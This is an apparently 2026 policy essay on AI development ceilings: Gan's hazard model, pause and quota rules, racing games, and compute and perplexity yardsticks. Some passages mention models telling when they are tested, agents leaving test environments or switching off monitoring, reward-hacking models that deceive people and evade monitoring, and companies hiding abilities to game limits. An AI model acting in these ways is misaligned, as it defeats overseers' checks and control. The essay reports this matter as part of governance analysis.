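The letter suggests that companies carry on more because of rivalry than because they are privately confident about safety. It describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. People who were strongly optimistic about safety would have less reason to want a way to slow everyone down, although some signatories also wanted time for the economy and society to adjust. If rivalry is the main cause, a ceiling that bound everyone would help many developers do what they would already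 prefer to do.

That does not mean the letter endorses a fixed ceiling. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, signed it but warned against "arbitrary thresholds that fail to capture true risk while stifling innovation". Song thinks any limits should rest on rigorous measurements of risk, which is closer to the case for an adjustable limit.

### What would tell weak optimism from strong

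Whether optimism counts as weak or strong depends on the regulator's standard as well as the developer's belief, so a regulator has to begin with its own estimate of the harm at stake. If it decided the possible loss was ten times as large as it had thought, much of what had counted as strong optimism would count as weak.

The most useful measurement would be how often a company's tests catch a dangerous model. Suppose the company is 90% confident that its model is safe before testing, and the tests find nothing. That result justifies the 97% confidence that the regulator in the first example requires only if the tests catch more than 70% of dangerous models.

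Independent researchers could estimate the detection rate by planting hidden faults in some models and giving the company's testers a mixture of sound and faulty ones. If the testers found 19 faults out of 20, a clean result would be strong evidence that a model was sound. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, especially if a capable model can tell when it is being tested. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on safety at Google, wrote alongside the letter that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Until they can, the detection rate for the worst dangers will remain uncertain.

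Companies could also build a record of forecasts about smaller dangers. Before training a model, staff would write down dated probabilities for particular events, such as an agent leaving its test environment or switching off its monitoring. These events are common enough that the forecasts could be scored within a year or two. A company that repeatedly gave a 1% chance to things that then happened would have shown that it was overconfident. Good scores would be less conclusive, because a company might predict minor failures well and still misjudge the rare event that causes a catastrophe.

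An anonymous survey could separate optimism from rivalry by asking employees whether they would train the next model if every competitor had verifiably stopped. Those who said yes would be confident enough to continue without competitive pressure, and the regulator would then have to ask why they were confident. Those who said no would be continuing because their competitors were. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic gave something like this reason in a comment on the letter: "We can't do this unless everyone does."

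## How much safety a delay buys

Even if every competitor stopped, the models already in use would keep running, and stopping would not make the next ones any safer. A permanent ceiling can still work, because nobody ever builds the dangerous models. But if the government plans to lift the ceiling eventually, the delay only postpones the danger unless somebody uses the time to reduce it.

In the main scenario that the economist Li Gan models in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A one-year halt near the start cuts the risk to about 20% if the computing power freed from capability research goes to safety research. If it all goes to customers instead, even a well-timed one-year halt leaves the risk at about 63%. A ceiling that only forbids large training runs allows developers to use the computing power either way.

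### Running a model and advancing to a stronger one

In Gan's model, the developer's stock of chips doubles every six months. At full speed, the developer uses 45% of them to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. The model covers the "takeoff" from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Quadrupling the chips in capability research doubles its speed, and research goes ten times as fast with the final AI as with the first. Progress therefore starts slowly and speeds up sharply. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the second half of the capability scale and three quarters of the danger fall in the last three months.

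The danger has two sources. State hazard is the danger of running a model of a given capability, which might act against its developer's intentions. It builds up with every month the model is in use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with every gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The total hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

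where F is capability, h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

As an invented example that ignores S, suppose a model at some level adds 1 point of risk for each month it is in use (state hazard), and advancing through that level adds 2 points in total (step hazard). A developer that takes two months to cross the level accumulates 2 + 2 = 4 points, and one that takes four months accumulates 4 + 2 = 6. The slower developer incurs half as much step hazard each month but for twice as many months, so slowing down adds state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged.

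Delay helps only through S. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both hazards for every later model, and in Gan's scenario a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. At the start of takeoff, the remaining hazard totals 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75). A month's halt then removes about 0.119 from this total and adds only 0.002 from running the existing model. By month 16, a halt with the same safety share does more harm than good, because the current model has become dangerous to run and little development is left for new knowledge to make safer.

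By the same figures, a permanent ceiling would have to be low to add much safety. A developer held at the start of takeoff, learning nothing more about safety, would take about 49 years to accumulate as much risk as full-speed development does in 18 months. Held halfway up the capability scale, the developer would take only a little over two years.

### What different rules do with a year

Gan also compares several of the AI Futures Project's pacing proposals, setting each so that it delays development by at most a year.

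| Rule | Risk if safety research is as productive as assumed | Risk if it is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas: 7.7% of chips for capability research, 25% for safety | 16% | 60% |
| Halt, with the freed research chips moved to safety | 20% | 54% |
| Halt, with all chips serving customers | 63% | 69% |
| Limit on the monthly risk | 65% | Over 99% |
| Age limit on the models used for research | 68% | 87% |

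*Full-speed development carries a 75% risk in both columns.*

The quotas and the first kind of halt do best because they put chips into safety research early, when almost all the danger is still ahead. The risk limit and the age limit add most of their time late, when the models in use are already dangerous. If safety research is weak, the developer spends that time running dangerous models without learning much about how to make them safe.

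If safety research achieved nothing, the quotas would raise the risk from 75% to about 80%, and the age limit would raise it to about 92%. A government therefore can't assume that a delay will reduce the risk. It needs some reason to believe that researchers will find useful protections during it.

### The least time that safety work can take

A government that wants to limit both risk and delay has to know how quickly safety research works. Gan supposes that the government makes two promises. The first is to keep the hazard at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Gan calls this a risk ceiling, although it caps the hazard and not the level of development. The second is a deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, in case a rival gets there first.

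The least time needed to keep the first promise follows in four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, a rate at which a catastrophe would arrive after about 11 days on average. That is 57 times the limit, so the hazard has to halve about 5.8 times.
2. Moving every chip to safety research would give it 20 times its usual share. Because returns diminish, knowledge would grow only 2.74 times as fast, and each halving would take 2.9 months.
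3. The required halvings would therefore take at least 17.2 months (multiplying before rounding).
4. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research were only 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the 17.2 months would become 30.

If productivity is below 0.57, no rule can fulfil both promises. Pausing at a different time or slowing down more smoothly would make no difference, because the developer needs the knowledge by the end and can't produce it any faster. A productivity of 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because the calculation assumes every chip goes to safety research for the whole 30 months, which leaves none to build the final model.

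### Learning first, then resuming

Gan finds a policy that works if research is only slightly more productive. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its chips into safety research and stays at the same capability. It then has four times as many chips as when it started, so it can follow the original full-speed path with an eighth of them instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research until takeoff ends, a year later than on the original path.

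This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a policy that works nor shows that none exists. At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with about 88% at full speed according to Gan's equations. If research is as productive as assumed, the risks are 2% with the policy and 75% at full speed. The headline comparison of 8% with 75% understates the policy's benefit because the two figures assume different levels of productivity.

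Under the policy, customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. They would receive nothing for the first 30 months, but the total loss seems modest because the later years count for much more as AI improves and chips multiply. Gan assumes that the company's stock of chips would still double every six months, though it is hard to see who would pay for them.

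If a government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, it could have the developer learn for 7.5 months and then resume development while leaving about 39% of its chips for customers. This would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1%, although customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years. The risk of catastrophe would be 8%.

Learning first works only if knowledge gained from early models still protects later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless over the course of takeoff, the policy would fail in Gan's own scenario, because it would need research to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed. It may then be better to halt later, as Bostrom suggests, when there are stronger models to study. If safety research also became three times as productive by the end, the best time for a one-year halt would be month 9, but that would leave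 a 27% risk, only slightly below the 30% from halting at once.

### Whose numbers these are

The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, including the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the year of available delay. The group thought regulation might lower the risk to about 40%. Gan assumes a one-year halt would produce that reduction and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for it to do so. We therefore can't use the scenario to judge whether safety research works, because it starts from the forecasters' belief that it does. Gan says nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

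Many people think the risk is much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%. When Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, the two bounds stay at 0.57 and 0.69 because the reruns tighten the limit in proportion, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018 respectively.

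Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 25% might see no need for a stricter limit. If the limit stayed at 0.0492, the final hazard would have to fall only about 12-fold. By the same formula, that would take at least 10.5 months, and the productivity below which no rule could work would be 0.35 instead of 0.57. A lower estimate of the risk therefore makes the promises easier to keep, unless the government also demands a stricter limit.

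A slower takeoff also helps. If takeoff took 36 months at full speed, the bounds would fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but learning first would mean losing 43% of five-year services.

Under the risk limit, the length of the delay also depends on how productive research turns out to be, which is unknown. If research were half as productive as assumed and the government kept its limit, development would run 25 months late instead of 12. A halt of fixed length would end on time, but with less safety than expected. A government that has to stay ahead of a rival may therefore prefer the halt, while one without a rival could let the delay grow.

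### Chips that accumulate during a halt

Learning first relies on the developer having many more chips after the halt, but those chips could also make later progress sudden. Suppose the developer halts for a year at the start of takeoff and then goes back to using half its chips for capability research. Takeoff would then take about 11 months instead of 18, so the halt would delay the end by only about five months. If chips kept doubling through a five-year halt, the whole takeoff would take less than a month under Gan's equations.

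The AI Futures Project warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. Its international plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

Whether sudden progress is more dangerous depends on what causes step hazard. Gan assumes that step hazard depends only on how far capability rises. Under that assumption, a quick takeoff is an advantage because the developer spends less time running dangerous models. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a one-year halt at the start would lower the risk from 75% to about 70%. A halt that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk, because the developer would be holding a more dangerous model.

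Gan acknowledges that the result could change if hazard rose faster than speed. That seems plausible. Researchers need time to test each model before training the next, and a developer that passes through five generations in a month can't learn much from the first before it builds the fifth. If so, a government could lose much of the safety gained from a halt if it lifted the ceiling without limiting the speed of later development. To limit the loss, it could cap the share of chips used for capability research, as in Gan's policy, or limit the number of chips during the halt, as the MIRI treaty draft would. Having fewer chips would make the restart less sudden but leave fewer for safety research.

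### How long a leader can wait

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. If the United States halted, the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. After a halt, China would have less and less left to copy.

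*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates from these estimates that if a rival six months behind needs a year to catch up, roughly 80% of its current progress must come from the leader. The figure is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. If the rival's progress were all its own and continued at its present pace, it would catch up in the length of the lead, four to eight months. The one-year estimate therefore rests on a guess about how much China depends on American work.

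A one-sided halt can still be worthwhile. In Gan's scenario with two countries, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone halts for a year and continues safety research, and to 27% if both countries halt for a year. So the benefit of the first year depends little on the rival's cooperation. The leader would lose its lead if it halted alone for more than a year, but a two-year halt by both countries would cut the risk to 7%.

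These results assume that the danger ends worldwide when the first country completes takeoff, for example because it uses its AI to protect everyone. If the rival's development remained dangerous until it finished too, the two-year mutual halt would leave a 79% risk. The case for a halt by one country, or even by two, therefore depends heavily on what the leader could do about its rival's AI after finishing its own. Gan also assumes that the rival learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

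Some one-sided rules make the world less safe. In the same scenario, a limit on monthly risk that applies only to the leader lowers the danger from the leader's own models but raises the total danger. It slows the leader near the end of takeoff, when models are very capable and a rival with weaker safety research can catch up. Quotas do better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

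A country could also use a halt to improve its position by protecting its secrets. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it.

### What racing models imply for a one-sided ceiling

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which every precaution slows a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the fastest team wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. Each team therefore has a reason to cut corners, which gives its rivals a reason to cut more.

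Suppose that a team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and that three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1 (again invented). If the others take no precautions, the leader can choose a safety level just below 0.3 and still win. If a one-sided ceiling stops the leader, the second team can choose a level of almost 0.6 and still beat the third. But if the third team's capability is 0.6, the second must stay below 0.1 to win. A ceiling that stops the leader is therefore most dangerous when the rivals it doesn't bind have similar capabilities.

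In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

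They found that if one firm can credibly commit to moving cautiously, its rivals slow down too. A law could provide that commitment. They also found that limiting resources such as computing power doesn't always make the race safer. When there are few firms, more resources for each can lower the risk, because the firms spend part of them on safety. A compute ceiling might therefore do less good in a concentrated industry than in a crowded one, unless it also stopped firms from responding by cutting safety work.

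Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when firms would slow down without a law requiring it. (Koh also co-authored the theorem on ceilings.) In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety.

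Suppose the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which a rival's capability reduces it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. There are then three cases:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms level with each other and with safety research can't sustain a slower pace.
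- If it lies between that figure and (1 − g)α, both racing and moving at the pace of safety research are stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, moving at the pace of safety research is stable and constant racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances at 0.8 of the top development speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Faster safety research therefore makes voluntary restraint possible at lower levels of risk, so using a delay for safety work could also make the next delay easier to agree on.

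The middle case is the hardest for a country considering a ceiling on its own firms, because the government would have to predict whether a rival would slow down after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races ends up with about 1.5% less value than if it had raced. The leader would gain by letting the rival catch up if the rival would then slow down. In the highest-risk case, a leader that starts level with safety research gains from a brief slowdown even if its rival never slows.

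*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can stop only once, which better matches a permanent ceiling. If one firm stops, the other continues until the profit from a little more development no longer justifies the risk of disaster. A permanent ceiling on one firm therefore doesn't hold the whole technology at that level. In this model, though, a firm's gain from advancing stays the same or shrinks as its competitor falls further behind, so the ceiling may still lead the rival to stop sooner, but only if the rival believes in the danger.

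When risk is high, each firm in this second model wants to stop if the other does. That fits the public statements of some developers. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined and replied, "I think so." If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they stop before the risk becomes too high. If they find out slowly, they may race until disaster strikes, and if they trust each other too little, they always do.

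### A mutual halt gets harder to maintain

The chips that accumulate during a halt also leave the leader less time to discover and respond to cheating on the agreement. Suppose both countries have halted and the follower secretly resumes development. If it resumes at the start of the halt, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumes after a year, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. If it had as many chips as the leader from the start, it would need 4.4 months.

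To deter cheating, the countries therefore have to monitor each other more intensively as the halt goes on. Each will do so only as long as it gains more from the agreement than the monitoring costs. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, the agreement can last until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

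## Whether a ceiling can be measured and enforced

To monitor a halt or any other ceiling, a regulator has to know how far each developer has got. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator sees the level of development exactly, but real AI development has no single level to measure. A government has to choose what to measure, and if it chooses badly, the AI capabilities it allows could keep growing even while the ceiling stays fixed.

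| Yardstick | What it measures | How it drifts | Who can check it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Arithmetic used to train one model | A run of the same size yields a more capable model each year | Inspectors with chip records, before and during the run |
| Total research compute | Arithmetic behind all work on stronger models | As above, and a limit set as a share also grows with the company's stock of chips | Auditors inside the company, from its records of each job |
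| Benchmark index | Average ability across many tests | Old tests stop telling models apart | Outside testers, once there is a model to test |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Particular skills, such as help with biological weapons | Tests go out of date as models and their tools change | Specialists with access to the model, once it exists |
| Perplexity | Skill at predicting text before later training | Models with the same score become more capable as later training improves | Testers with the unfinished model and a shared text |

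### How a cap on computing power drifts

The MIRI team assumed that methods become at least three times as efficient each year. At exactly three times, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would, after two years, allow a model that once took 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Holding capability constant would then require cutting the cap to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. At that rate, the cap would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^25 after two years. But their range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the cap could need to be anywhere between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.0 × 10^25.

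The rate may also depend on model size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the past gain came from methods that help most at large scale, and that small models had progressed far more slowly than people assumed. A low ceiling may therefore drift more slowly than a high one.

Other evidence suggests that the drift is now faster. Ho and colleagues used data up to 2023 and judged models by how well they predicted text, so their estimate leaves out most of what companies have since gained from reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks, and the company adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Companies have used it to build "reasoning models", which reason at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index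 has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws are largely based on the assumption that capability comes from scaling up pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and an ordinary answer takes 10^15. If the company lets the model reason a thousand times longer, each answer takes 10^18, and a million such answers take 10^24, or 1% of the training compute. The answers may be much better, but a cap on training doesn't cover the extra computation. A cap can cover reinforcement learning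 if it counts all training, as the one in the MIRI treaty draft does. Reasoning at run time needs a separate limit, such as Aguirre's cap on operations per second.

### Counting all research

A company that can't do one large training run can still do many small ones, and final training runs use only a small part of its research compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore propose counting all the compute a company uses. The company would log every job on its chips, along with the person responsible, the code and the data. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. Work that improves both capability and safety would count as capability research. The company would then publish the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor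 would verify the figures.

Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Suppose a company disguises a capability project as safety work, and it uses 1% of the compute in this category. A single sample would have a 26% chance of including the project, but the chance that at least one of 26 samples over a year would include it is more than 99.9%. The auditor would still have to recognize that the project was capability research.

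Dean and Larsen concede that the basic scheme would not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. They think tougher auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% limit on capability research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allowed. Dean and Larsen worry most about mislabelled jobs and work on computers outside the company. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on research inputs needs records like these, even a limit on which models researchers may use, because a company could break the rule on chips that nobody monitors.

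A limit on the share of compute slows development but doesn't stop it at any level. In Gan's scenario, a company's stock of chips doubles every six months, so 15% of the stock a year from now would equal 60% of today's. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by one year. They want governments to use that year to put something more durable in place.

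### Perplexity

A ceiling based on perplexity would limit how well a model predicts text, however much computing power was used to train it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate perplexity. The tester records the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity.

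For example, suppose the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a ceiling on capability sets a minimum perplexity.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed this measure as a shared basis for limits. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports OpenAI's own scores since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of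 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Pachocki asks developers to commit to limits that they will not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

OpenAI may not be far from that range. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord,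 a philosopher, suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

A perplexity limit, unlike a cap on FLOP, still constrains a company that finds a better pretraining method. The method lets the company build a stronger model with the same compute, but it also lowers the model's loss, which brings the model closer to the limit just as using more chips would. Developers can also track the loss during pretraining and stop a run as it nears the limit.

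### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) describes Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal capability index.

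| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

*OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different code, so their figures are not comparable with each other.*

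A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points with almost no change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly says that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more capable.

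The capability that a perplexity limit permits therefore also rises over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year. If the result applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and after three years it would permit models about 21 points stronger. A binding limit would make companies put more effort into the kinds of training it didn't restrict, so permitted capability could rise faster than this estimate.

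Kaplan thinks this shift could be dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for a high score, and a model can often get one by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. A limit on pretraining alone would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which carries this risk.

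### Can anyone compare the scores?

At present each company measures perplexity on its own private code. From these scores, a regulator could see whether a company's loss was falling faster than before but not which company was ahead. Even on the same text, the scores depend on how a company divides words into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative log probabilities add up to 90 for each. The loss is the average per token, so it is 0.90 if the passage has 100 tokens and 0.69 if it has 130. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic sooner.

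This problem looks solvable. A tester can divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov made a similar adjustment and found that using code, web pages or other text made little difference to the result. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test text.

Cheating is harder to prevent. Companies now compete to show good scores, but under a ceiling they would want to look less capable. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model which could never write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and might still be extremely capable. A company could also make a smaller change. If a model with a loss of 0.69 gave one token in every thousand a probability of 10^−30, its average loss would rise by 0.07 to 0.76, on the safe side of Pachocki's range, but it would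 remain almost as capable. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and retrain the model briefly to recover any ability the company had hidden. They admit that it may be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company has a legitimate reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

A score can mislead even when nobody has manipulated it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity will not always favour the more accurate model. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 55% on each of ten yes-or-no questions. It gets all ten right, with a loss of 0.60. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 95% on eight questions and 40% on the other two. It gets two wrong but has a lower loss, 0.22.

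Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because the limit would create a first standard that governments and companies could improve. They would also limit research into better training methods, as the MIRI draft would, so that a rule-breaker or a thief would not have a stock of unused methods to exploit.

### Measuring capability directly

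The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how it uses item response theory to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. This can place two models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other results link those benchmarks. In the method's simplest form, a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 98% if it is four units higher.

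Once every model scores near the maximum on a test, the scores no longer show which models are more capable. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their results. An index has to keep adding harder tests, and whoever chooses them influences the next models' scores. If a law set the ceiling at a fixed number on the index, that person would have some control over the ceiling.

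The scores also have margins of error. Epoch AI gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3. A ceiling at 145 would fall inside that interval, so a court could not say with confidence whether the model was legal. At 14 points a year, the interval spans four months of progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

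An average can also hide the ability that matters. A model might be mediocre at most tasks but very good at designing pathogens, and its index score would barely reflect that. Tests for dangerous abilities measure such skills directly, so they come closer than the other measures to what a regulator wants to know. But they cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, and Pachocki suspects that nobody may yet be testing for the next important abilities.

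### What inspectors can establish

Records of chip sales let a regulator calculate the most computation a developer could do in a given time. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second. Running at full speed, they would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. If the company has no other chips, the regulator can rule out a run of that size in the next year without inspecting the site. Smuggled and rented chips are therefore the main weakness of this method.

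An inspector who visits the data centre can count the chips and measure their power draw, but this shows only that the chips are busy. To find out what they are doing, the inspector needs records of the work. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips save occasional snapshots of the model's weights, and the developer hands over the code and data it says it used. The inspector then repeats a short stretch of the training and checks whether it leads from one snapshot to the next. A developer that had trained a different model, or trained for longer than it said, would have trouble producing a consistent record.

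Reinforcement learning makes this work harder because much of the training consists of running a model and scoring its answers, which from outside looks much like serving customers. The logs in Dean and Larsen's scheme would therefore record whether a model's output goes back into training.

Outside testers can establish that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. Failing to find the ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because tests can understate what a model can do. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post suggests placing evaluators inside the companies as well as using independent testers, and adds that scrutiny by regulators might discourage companies from gaming the measure.

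All these methods work only if inspectors know where to look. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that they may eventually have to look almost everywhere, because developers with small budgets will catch up with the leaders. The argument depends on diminishing returns to computing power. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of a model's avoidable error, and the leader always has a thousand times as much compute as a small developer. If the small developer's error starts at 1, the leader's starts at 0.51. After five more tenfold increases for both, the errors are 0.33 and 0.17, and the gap has shrunk from 0.49 to 0.16. Even if the leader's compute grew faster, the gap could never exceed the small developer's avoidable error, which keeps falling.

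If this is right, a ceiling on large runs mostly delays dangerous models. Suppose such a model takes 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. If efficiency triples each year, a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP could build it in a little over four years, in a data centre too small to attract attention. But the argument concerns a fixed prediction task, and small differences in prediction may matter a great deal. Pachocki expects transformative abilities from a fall in loss of less than 0.1. OpenAI's loss has also been falling faster, which suggests that the leading developers are not yet close to a limit on further improvement.

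### The margin that late detection requires

A limit on capability needs a safety margin for late detection, just as a cap on computing power needs breakout time. For a capability index, the margin should cover the progress a developer could make between one test and the date an order to stop takes effect, plus the error in the score. Suppose testers examine the company's best model every three months, and an order takes effect a month after the test. At 14 points a year, capability could rise by 4.7 points in those four months. With a measurement error of 2 points, the ceiling should be 6.7 points below the dangerous level.

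That calculation assumes steady progress. If a company moved straight from a model like GPT-4o to one like o1, the jump of 15.5 points on Anthropic's index would exceed the whole margin, and the first test of the new model would come too late. Testing partly trained versions would help, but a company can also strengthen a finished model with better tools or more time to reason. A limit set by capability alone therefore has to allow for the largest step a developer might take at once.

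The same reasoning applies to perplexity. Loss has recently fallen by 0.156 a year. At that rate, a regulator that needed four months to respond would have to stop models at a loss of about 0.75 to keep them from reaching 0.70. That is very close to the level at which OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems.

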